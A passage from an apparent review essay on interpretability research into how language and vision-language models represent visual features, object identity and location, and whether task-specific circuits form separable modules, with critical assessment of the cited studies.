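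Whether the eye feature activates on a character or shape depends on the context. An @ sign alone did not activate it. The top two lines of the head were enough context in the ASCII face, and a single circle was enough in the SVG face. Activation also depended on details such as the number of characters in each line and the size of the SVG canvas.

To see how much the context matters, the researchers moved parts of the drawings to other places in the text:

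| Drawing | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Eyes placed before the rest of the face | The eye feature is inactive |
| Dog drawn by Claude | One eye placed before the torso | That eye no longer activates the feature, but the other eye and the pupils do |
| Dog drawn by Claude | Mouth and tail curves moved away from the eyes | The mouth feature responds most to the dog's red collar |
| Dog drawn by a person | Nose moved from before the eyes to after them | A nose feature appears |

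This is partly because Claude processes text from left to right, so its activations at the eyes can't depend on a face that comes later. SVG also paints shapes in the order of the code, so a filled face hides any eyes listed before it. The collar is harder to explain. It is a rounded red rectangle, which could well be a mouth in another drawing, but it also came soon after the eyes in the code, and Tarng and colleagues leave open whether its shape or its position made the difference. In the dog drawing, the ears and nose also partly activated the eye feature, which the researchers compare to people seeing faces in clouds.

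They then tested whether such features affect what a model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without intervention, the model drew another smiley. When they pushed a "smile" feature in the negative direction, the model drew a frown, and a weaker push produced a straight mouth. The same feature turned an ASCII smile into a frown. A "cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The researchers had found these features in plain sentences about smiles and cats, so words and drawings share the features they changed.

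This is good evidence that a shared feature can control drawing, but weaker evidence about recognition. Steering worked best with features that make a particular word more likely as output, rather than features that respond to a shape in the input. To test recognition directly, researchers could suppress the eye feature while the model reads a drawing of a face, then ask the model what the drawing shows. Tarng and colleagues report no such test.

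The researchers call their results preliminary and ask readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They don't report how often the features miss an eye or respond to something else. They describe the eye feature as sensitive to the colour of circles, but also say that such features withstand changes in colour and radius, and they give no figures for the size of either effect. Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, so its features don't show what a model could learn from text alone. The researchers also did not trace what activates the features, so the third premise, that an identifiable circuit computes them, remains untested for drawings.

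### The width of a line

Another team at Anthropic did trace a mechanism for a simpler visual property. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their length in characters. Suppose earlier lines run to 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the likely next word takes up ten. Only eight characters are left, so the model should predict a line break.

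Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. This count lies along a curve in six dimensions of the residual stream, with neighbouring counts close together. Other heads compare it with the width of earlier lines, which also lies along a curve. Their weights rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is just below the width. Several of these heads, each with a different offset, together indicate how much space remains. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the expected next word.

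Interventions support this account. Replacing the model's activation with the average for a different count changed whether it predicted a line break. Removing the six dimensions hurt predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also used the mechanism to cause an error. In records of code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the character pair @@, which can mark a new starting point for counting. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary prose, the same heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

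The first three premises are well supported for line width, although the researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. A similar count might contribute to the eye feature, which is sensitive to the length of ASCII lines, but neither team has traced such a connection.

### What text teaches a model about appearance

A text-only model can't take images as input, so Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, measured its visual knowledge indirectly. They trained language models on different amounts and kinds of text, connected them to a vision encoder, and trained them further on captioned images and questions. If two models get the same image training but one answers questions about images better, the difference must come from the text.

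Han and colleagues tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images, reading text and charts, questions that need outside knowledge, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging spatial relations. Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters each, the rank correlation was 0.37 between general and reading scores, and 0.33 between knowledge and vision-centric scores. Correlations between a score from one pair and a score from the other were very weak or slightly negative. Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model at least two separate parts, one for perception and one for reasoning.

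Visual reasoning and perception also seemed to come from different kinds of text. Code, mathematics and science texts improved visual reasoning, and the average score kept rising until they made up about 75% of the training data. A small amount of text describing visual things helped, but adding more soon made little difference. A broad sample of web pages worked best for perception, especially on a test of identifying small or medium-sized objects in a picture. Perception also depended more on the choice of vision encoder and on later training with images, while reasoning texts helped about as much with each of three encoders.

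The division is less clean than this makes it sound. A correlation of 0.37 means that one ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other, so even the two perception scores have little in common. Han and colleagues themselves call the labels a simplification. Their largest experiment also fits the theory poorly. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture that suits language tasks and one in which the share of reasoning texts was higher, at about 52% instead of 33%:

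| Benchmark group | Language mixture | More reasoning texts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 | 2.7 |
| Text and charts | 21.5 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Vision-centric | 46.3 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

The last two rows show the smallest gains, but they should show the largest if reasoning texts mainly improve visual reasoning. Chance could explain some of this, since there is only one model per mixture.

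The study provides good evidence that text alone prepares a model for visual tasks. It provides much less evidence about how the model stores what it has learned, because Han and colleagues compared whole models by their scores and did not look for features or circuits that represent how objects look. Separate scores across many models also don't show that any one model has separate components.

### What the vision encoder has already done

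Vision encoders divide an image into small square patches and compute a vector for each. A small network called an adapter then converts these vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the tokens of the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several of the following studies use, divides each image into 24 rows of 24 patches. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. This training rewards telling a dog from a cat, so the encoder can distinguish many objects before anyone connects it to a language model.

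Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, examined when object recognition happens inside the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They passed the output of each encoder layer directly to the language model, skipping the remaining encoder layers. They then applied the unembedding matrix to each image token at the language model's 25th layer and recorded the most likely word. On 50 images, words for local attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from the fifth encoder layer and peaked at about the fifteenth. Names of objects, such as "bear", then replaced them. The encoder has 24 layers, so by this measure it moves from attributes to objects in roughly its last third.

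The researchers acknowledge that their method may make the encoder's earlier layers look less informative than they are, because the adapter learned to convert the encoder's final output and may convert earlier layers badly. They still consider the method reasonable because each layer's output stays in the residual stream. Every word they recorded had also passed through most of the language model, so the results can't show exactly how much of the recognition happens in the encoder.

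### Neurons for objects

Early work on the language model's contribution looked at single neurons. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, report that Schwettmann and colleagues found "multimodal neurons" in 2023 that link pictures to words even inside the text-only part of a model. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, later recorded all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it processed 23,000 images with descriptions. Some neurons responded mainly to image tokens, some mainly to text, and some to both. One was active on the doughnuts in a photograph and on the word "doughnuts" in its description, much like the eye feature in Claude. These observations show only when neurons are active, not what they do.

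Sato and Takagi added an intervention in MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model. They edited an object out of a photograph, looked for neurons whose activations changed, and used a gradient-based estimate to select those that mattered for the object's name in the caption. When they added strong noise to these neurons, the object tended to vanish from the caption. In one caption, a bear on a rocky outcrop became "a large, dark-haired man", while the rocks remained. The noise also affected other objects less than noise in the neurons that Schwettmann's method selects did. This suggests that a limited set of neurons in the language model is involved in naming at least some objects.

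### Naming an object and finding it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared naming an object with locating it in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5 8B. They asked each model to list the objects in a photograph and, in a separate test, to give the coordinates of a box around a given object. They scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two boxes covered. A prediction counted as correct if this ratio exceeded a threshold, and the final score is the average success rate at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

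A model can often guess an object from its surroundings, such as a refrigerator from a kitchen. The researchers therefore made a control set by removing the object from each photograph and filling the gap with a plausible background. They kept only the pairs in which all three models identified the object in the original and failed to identify it in the edited version, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

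They then looked for the information within the image tokens. They replaced the tokens that overlap the object with an average image token, after the encoder had finished its work, and compared the damage with that from replacing a similar number of random tokens. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Task | No change | Object's tokens replaced | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
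| LLaVA 7B | Locating | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | Naming | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA 13B | Locating | 47.0 | 7.4 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA 13B | Naming | 65.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| InternVL 8B | Locating | 72.6 | 11.3 | 70.5 |
| InternVL 8B | Naming | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.0 |

Most of the information about an object stays in the tokens that cover it, and the models use that information. Some of it spreads to neighbouring tokens. When the researchers also replaced a one-token margin around the object, naming in the smaller LLaVA model fell further, from 19.4% to 11.3%, and locating fell to 0.7%.

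A shuffling test shows how differently the two tasks use these tokens. The researchers changed the order of the image tokens, either only within the object or across the whole image:

| Model | Task | No change | Shuffled within the object | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Locating | 35.3 | 35.3 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA 7B | Naming | 58.1 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA 13B | Locating | 47.0 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
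| LLaVA 13B | Naming | 65.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| InternVL 8B | Locating | 72.6 | 37.7 | 4.7 |
| InternVL 8B | Naming | 83.3 | 83.2 | 81.2 |

Object naming hardly depends on the order of the image tokens. If the language model had to assemble a dog from separate tokens for an ear and a paw, rearranging the tokens should make the dog much harder to recognise. The encoder has probably already combined the parts, so that single tokens carry enough information to identify the object. This result is stronger evidence than the word counts from separate encoder layers, and it suggests that the encoder does most of the recognition of common objects before the language model begins.

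Unlike an object's identity, its position is something the language model largely has to work out for itself. Probes could recover each token's position from the encoder's early layers but hardly at all from its last ones. In the language model, position was hard to recover at first but then became much easier, most of all at about layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA model and layer 7 in InternVL. The four corners of the image remained easy to identify throughout, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues think the language model uses them to reconstruct the rows of the grid.

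They propose that the model treats an object as a container: any tokens that carry the object's identity mark the area it occupies, however they are arranged. When they copied random tokens from an object into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match, which supports this proposal. The shuffling results for LLaVA are also consistent with it. The InternVL results fit much less well. Shuffling within the object cut InternVL's score almost in half, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that locating drops only slightly.

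### The attention heads for each task

To find the components responsible, the researchers used activation patching on 50 pairs of images, one attention head at a time, from the run with the object into the run without it. They measured how far the model moved towards the correct answer. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the right tokens:

share recovered = (object absent − patched) / (object absent − object present)

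If perplexity is 5 without the object, 2 with it and 4.4 after patching a head, that head recovers (5 − 4.4) / (5 − 2), or 20% of the difference. Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The few that mattered were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

The ten most important heads for naming objects and the ten for locating them had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the heads for the two tasks as largely distinct. But the top 50 for each task shared 20 heads in the smaller LLaVA model, 15 in the larger one and 18 in InternVL. Two unrelated lists of 50 drawn from the smaller LLaVA model's 1,024 attention heads would share only two or three by chance.

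Zeroing either the most important heads for locating or the heads for naming reduced the locating score much more than zeroing unimportant heads. The researchers infer that the model first identifies an object and then finds its extent, which would make locating depend on naming. They measured only locating in this test, so it doesn't show whether the model could still name objects without the heads for locating. They have a good list of components for each task and a probable order for the tasks, but not yet a circuit in the full sense, because the list doesn't show what each head computes or how the heads and MLPs pass information to one another.

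### Tracing circuits in Gemma 3

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to map these connections in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers on a mixture of text and images, then built attribution graphs for individual images and prompts.

In one experiment, the model was given a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". The researchers suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated features for Earth's appearance, which they had found in a separate graph. The later features and the answer changed to match Earth, just as later computation followed the edited board in the Othello work.

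In other graphs, features that represent both how something looks and what it means appeared only from about layer 20. Most earlier features represented one or the other. A picture of Mars also activated a feature for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the prompt referred to them. When the model counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand, features for hands were strongly active and led to "five", while visual features for the number six stayed weak. Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the encoder, which seems to emphasise the general idea of a hand, and partly to the language model, which amplifies that emphasis.

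Identifying these circuits relies heavily on human judgement. Software computes the graph, but experts decide what each feature means and which features to group into one node. For image tokens, they work from maps of where the encoder attends, which sometimes miss the relevant part of the picture. Computing what the roughly 1,000 features in one graph respond to takes about 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and people must then interpret the features. The researchers say the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult, and they judged the effects of their interventions by inspection.

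Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues ran their interventions in the replacement model, whereas Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs in the original model. The Mars experiment therefore shows that the features control the replacement model's answer, and it would be more convincing if the same edit worked in Gemma 3 itself. For now, Yang and colleagues' results provide plausible examples for the third premise but no measured success rate.

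### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A model may answer wrongly even when an image token contains the right information. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this explains a wrong answer in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, with a list of possible answers for each question.

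The first probe tests whether the right answer is present in the tokens that cover the object. At each layer, it applies the unembedding matrix to these tokens and ranks the words of the vocabulary. If the object is red and "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.8. The probe averages the scores over the object at each layer, and a simple classifier uses these averages to decide whether the evidence for "red" is present. The image tokens come before the question, so they can't contain information from the question. A second probe uses attention to check whether the model can pick out the object, and an error counts as "encoded but unused" only if both probes succeed.

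Given a random correct attribute and a random incorrect one, the combined probe ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. On this basis, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Because the probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image, enough to weaken the evidence but not enough to change the right answer, and counted how often the probe then found nothing:

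share encoded ≥ 1 − (share with nothing found, original images) / (share with nothing found, noisy images)

Suppose the probe finds nothing in 15% of errors on the original images and in 60% on the noisy ones. Assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the probe finds nothing at least 60% of the time. The 15% must then include at least 60% of the errors where the evidence is missing, so the evidence is missing in at most 15 / 60, or 25%, of errors on the original images and present in at least 75%. With the real figures, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

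The bound depends on that assumption, which nobody can check directly because there is no independent record of what the model has encoded. The assumption could fail if the probe relies on what is typical. A token for a banana may rank "yellow" highly whatever colour the encoder registered, and the probe's results would then include evidence that did not come from the picture. The researchers also used human annotations to give the probe the object's exact location, whereas the model has to find the object before it can use the tokens. The model may have left some evidence unused because it failed to locate it.

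An intervention gives some independent support. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text tokens to the object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not, a difference in the direction they had predicted. It also made just under 5% of previously correct answers wrong. But about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, so either attention to the object is only part of the problem or the probe overestimates the evidence. The 12% also suggests that the probe misses some evidence, although a few of these corrections could be lucky guesses from a short list of options. All of these figures concern attributes of an object that the question has already named, and the share could be quite different for errors in which a model mistakes one object for another.

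## Whether specialised circuits amount to modules

The circuits described so far are specialised, but the fourth premise also requires that the circuit for one domain can be damaged or changed with little effect on the others. Most of the experiments above can't show this because each looked at a single domain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared four domains and concluded that large models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. Other researchers have looked for modules in language models and found much less clear divisions. They disagree partly because people use the word "module" in at least four senses.

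### Four senses of "module"

Functional specialisation is the weakest sense of modularity. It means only that some components matter much more for one kind of task than for others. Examples are the separate attention heads for naming and locating objects, and the Othello neurons that each detect a few line patterns. Specialised components can still depend heavily on one another.

Separability under damage, the condition in the fourth premise, is stronger. The idea comes from neuropsychology. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can have severe trouble with language and still calculate and reason about what other people think. This pattern alone isn't conclusive, because language might be more fragile than the other abilities and fail first after any damage. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs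 only one ability and damage to another part impairs only the other.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a stricter definition of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are informationally encapsulated, meaning they can't use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that perception and language comprehension worked like this and that general reasoning did not. In a transformer, all layers read from the same residual stream, so the architecture doesn't encapsulate anything, although training could produce a circuit that reads only a small part of the stream. Ablation doesn't test for encapsulation. To do that, an experimenter would change information that shouldn't affect the circuit and check that its output stays the same.

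Finally, engineers can build separate parts into a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Han and colleagues note that developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency. The experts are separate by construction, but the basic design doesn't assign them particular subjects, such as arithmetic or grammar. Designers can also encourage specialised regions through training. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) placed the units of a pretrained model on an artificial sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. Clusters then formed for faces, speech, language and demanding reasoning, among other things. The fourth premise, however, is about what ordinary training produces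 without such intervention.

### Faces and objects

Some of the earlier evidence for unprompted specialisation came from image recognition. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues trained convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, to recognise both faces and objects. According to Han and colleagues, these networks split into two distinct subnetworks, one for each task. *A tale of two lexica* describes another comparison from the same work, between two networks with the same architecture, one trained only on faces and the other only on objects. Each did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it. The features that suit faces evidently don't suit objects very well, so a network that has to recognise both benefits from keeping the two sets of features separate.

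Face-selective neurons are not enough to show this kind of learned division. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues reported such neurons in an untrained network with randomly shuffled weights. Studies of modules therefore need interventions or a comparison with a network that can't do the task, preferably both.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

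Han and colleagues chose tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. They used 8 tasks for language, 20 for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), and 9 each for physical and social reasoning. The six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" is paired with "130 − 129 =", and a flashlight pointed at charcoal, which absorbs the light, is paired with one pointed at a steel blade, which reflects it. The researchers included a task for a model only if it got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to telling the two versions apart, and kept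 the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons that two sets share by the number that appear in either set. The index is lower than the share of one set that also belongs to the other. Suppose that two tasks have 1,000 top neurons each, out of a million. If the sets share 58 neurons, they contain 1,942 different neurons between them, and the index is 58 / 1,942, or 3.0%. With random sets, each neuron in the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the second, so the expected number of shared neurons is one and the index is about 0.05%. Converted in this way, the averages across the six models are:

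| Pair of sets | Jaccard index | Shared neurons per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05% | 1 |
| Tasks from different domains | 3.0% | 58 |
| Tasks from the same domain | 12.9% | 229 |

Tasks from the same domain share about four times as many neurons as tasks from different domains. But tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than chance would predict, so their circuits are not disjoint. Chance is an easy baseline to exceed, since the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, and some neurons probably affect almost any answer. Tasks from the same domain also share fewer neurons than one might expect if they used a single module. Fewer than a quarter of a task's top neurons are among the top neurons of another typical task in its domain.

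The researchers then intervened on the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another. They gave these neurons the values they would have had on the alternative version of the second task's problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop from own domain's neurons | Drop in other domains from its neurons | Drop from other domains' neurons |
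|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages because it has the most tasks, accounting for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations in the ablation test. If all four domains counted equally, the average within-domain drop would be about 19 points.

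The clearest double dissociation is between language and reasoning. Interfering with the neurons for either one hardly affects the other. In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, its answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors. When they set the top physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead, the answer was grammatical but wrong.

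The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating other domains' neurons reduced accuracy on social tasks nearly half as much as ablating the social neurons did, and neither of the two comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). Social tasks do share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks, which is evidence of specialisation but not yet of separability.

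### How much damage the ablations do

Swapping in values from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so it is not quite the same as damaging the neurons. When Han and colleagues used mean ablation on Qwen2.5-32B instead, the within-domain drops shrank to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.9 for social reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning, while the drops in other domains were about 0.6 points. The within-domain drops were still larger, but physical reasoning fell so little that the model must be able to do most of it without these neurons.

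A larger lesion does more damage but is less selective. The table below shows the overlap averaged over the six models and the drop in accuracy after a swap for Qwen2.5-32B. The chance level follows from the same reasoning as before.

| Share of neurons | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Overlap by chance | Drop, same domain | Drop, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
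| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues infer that specialisation is concentrated in the neurons with the highest scores, which seems right but also limits the claim. The top 5% of neurons for a task clearly contribute more to it than the top 0.1%, and interfering with that top 5% lowers performance in other domains by 16.6 points.

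The method may also miss some of what the domains share. Attribution patching compares two versions of a problem, so a neuron that must be in the same state for both scores zero. Han and colleagues applied it only to MLP neurons at the last token before the answer, so the comparison excludes attention heads and anything the model does while reading the earlier part of the question. The mean ablations offer some reassurance about neurons that stay in the same state, because they would have damaged those too, but only if the neurons were already on one of the lists.

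### Whether the prompts produce the groups

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary and not reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks according to how similar their prompts are. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings:

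| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.36 |
| Word frequencies | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

They also tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicts overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with every similarity measure, but the coefficient was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. Similar meaning therefore probably explains part of the overlap, though not all of it.

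Another control used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both versions. Tasks from the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. If the datasets alone produced the four groups, the three kinds of reasoning should have separated in GPT-2 as well. This evidence is limited, though, because attribution patching can detect little in a model that barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem.

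The format of the tasks remains a concern because seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples and ask it to label a third, with a word such as "floats" or "sinks". Neurons that help to choose between two labels would then appear to be neurons for physical reasoning. Three of the social tasks use a similar format, which might partly explain why physical reasoning overlaps the most with other domains. A simple test would be to compare the seven physical tasks in this format with the other two.

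Many of the tasks are also closely related. Eight of the formal tasks are four types of arithmetic problem, each written once in digits and once in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Tasks this similar would share neurons whether or not a module covers the whole domain. Han and colleagues also report that arithmetic shares substantially more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning. This is stronger evidence for a module, since sums and Python functions are written quite differently.

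Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, both during training and when a model has to use several at once. A detective novel, for instance, can require logic, physics and an understanding of motives on the same page. Saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in the brain, can't be the reason here because training doesn't penalise active neurons. But the study doesn't test the interference account directly. Since superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, the expected separation depends on how often ordinary text mixes the domains.

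### Two meanings of losing language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a test that neuroscientists developed to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% of units in the residual stream that responded most selectively to sentences. They then ablated these units in ten of the models. Mistral 7B normally completes "The quick brown fox" with the phrase about the lazy dog, but after the ablation it repeated "fool". Ablating the same number of random units did not affect the completion. Ablating even 0.125% of the units greatly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding.

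Similar tests for other brain networks gave mixed results. Ablating the units for demanding reasoning hurt performance on difficult maths problems in the expected way in only three of ten models. The effect appeared in four models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe.

These experiments show specialisation for language, but not a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that the brain's separation of language from thought is not evident in these models, because a model without its language units can't process any question put to it in words. Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, however, guessed in an article by Peterse (2025) that the damaged models could probably still do everything except language well, but said that the team had not tested this.

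Han and colleagues selected different units from AlKhamissi and colleagues, so their finding that interfering with language neurons lowers scores in other domains by only half a point contradicts this result less than it seems to. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond to sentences in general, which a model presumably needs to read a question. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that determine the choice between two words, such as "stand" and "stands". A model that gets verb agreement wrong can still understand a problem about rubber bands. Han and colleagues therefore separated reasoning mostly from grammar and word choice, not from the ability to understand language.

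In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that AlKhamissi and colleagues found a language network. A few units in a transformer have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a method that selects units by differences in activity is likely to pick them. Even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero would produce gibberish whatever their function. The comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because a random sample would contain few of these outliers. Ablating large-valued units that don't prefer sentences would be a better control.

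The choice of method matters even for telling two languages apart. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an audit of 17 models in which ablating neurons for Chinese always hurt Chinese more than English, but ablating neurons for English did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Which neurons counted as selective also depended on whether the analysis ranked them by activity or by estimated effect on the output, since a neuron can be very active for a language but have little effect on the output.

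### Circuits for grammar and circuits for facts

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits, including attention heads, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Five others tested what they call functional competence, such as recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they found the smallest set of edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of all edges.

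They compared circuits by their overlap, again with the Jaccard index, and by cross-task faithfulness. The latter is the share of performance on one task that survives when only the circuit for another task is left intact. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

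The overlap figures give little support for a single module for linguistic form, because two tasks about form share hardly more edges than a task about form and a task about facts. Only near-duplicates, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, had a high overlap (0.43). Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how much of the performance on one task is recovered by another task's circuit, separates the two groups better. When the researchers clustered the tasks by this measure, the tasks about form grouped together. The separation was clearer still for circuits made of neurons or whole components. But a circuit for one task about form typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another.

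Every circuit also included every MLP layer. Hanna and colleagues describe an "MLP backbone" that serves all the tasks. This is compatible with the study of 46 tasks, since different neurons within an MLP can serve different tasks. But removing one of these circuits by deleting whole layers would also remove parts of the others.

Related kinds of grammar may still share a mechanism. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement rely on the same units. The best description of these results might be that mechanisms serve small families of tasks, such as agreement or keeping track of objects. Whether such families combine into something as broad as "language" seems to depend on the model, the tasks chosen and how overlap is measured.

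### Searching for modules without choosing the tasks

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance which tasks belong together. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to sort neurons and text samples simultaneously into a fixed number of modules, in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm moves each neuron, and then each sample, to whichever module most improves the product of two scores. One score is the average activity of neurons on the samples in their own module, and the other is higher when the modules are similar in size. The algorithm repeats this until nothing moves.

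With ten modules, one group of neurons was most active on programming and another on writing. With twenty, these split into groups for narrower categories such as debugging and creative writing. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the activity of each of 15 modules identified a text's category about 82% of the time. Using groups from a standard clustering method gave 79%, so any sensible grouping of neurons provides much of this information.

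The search can't show that the modules are separate, because its rules assign every neuron to exactly one module. It would divide even a network with no modules, although that division might be less informative. It also groups neurons by which ones are active together, not by their effects. Yu and colleagues therefore provide evidence that groups of neurons specialise by topic, and ablating one of their modules would show whether it is more than such a group.

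Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found weaker evidence for modules. They pruned three models of about 7 billion parameters separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and recorded which weight matrices kept most of their weights. They also used ChatGPT 3.5 to label the skills that each question requires. They then combined these results into a network linking skills to weight matrices, and looked for tightly connected communities within it. Each community of weight matrices had its own mixture of skills, but the communities of skills did not match categories from cognitive science such as memory or social cognition.

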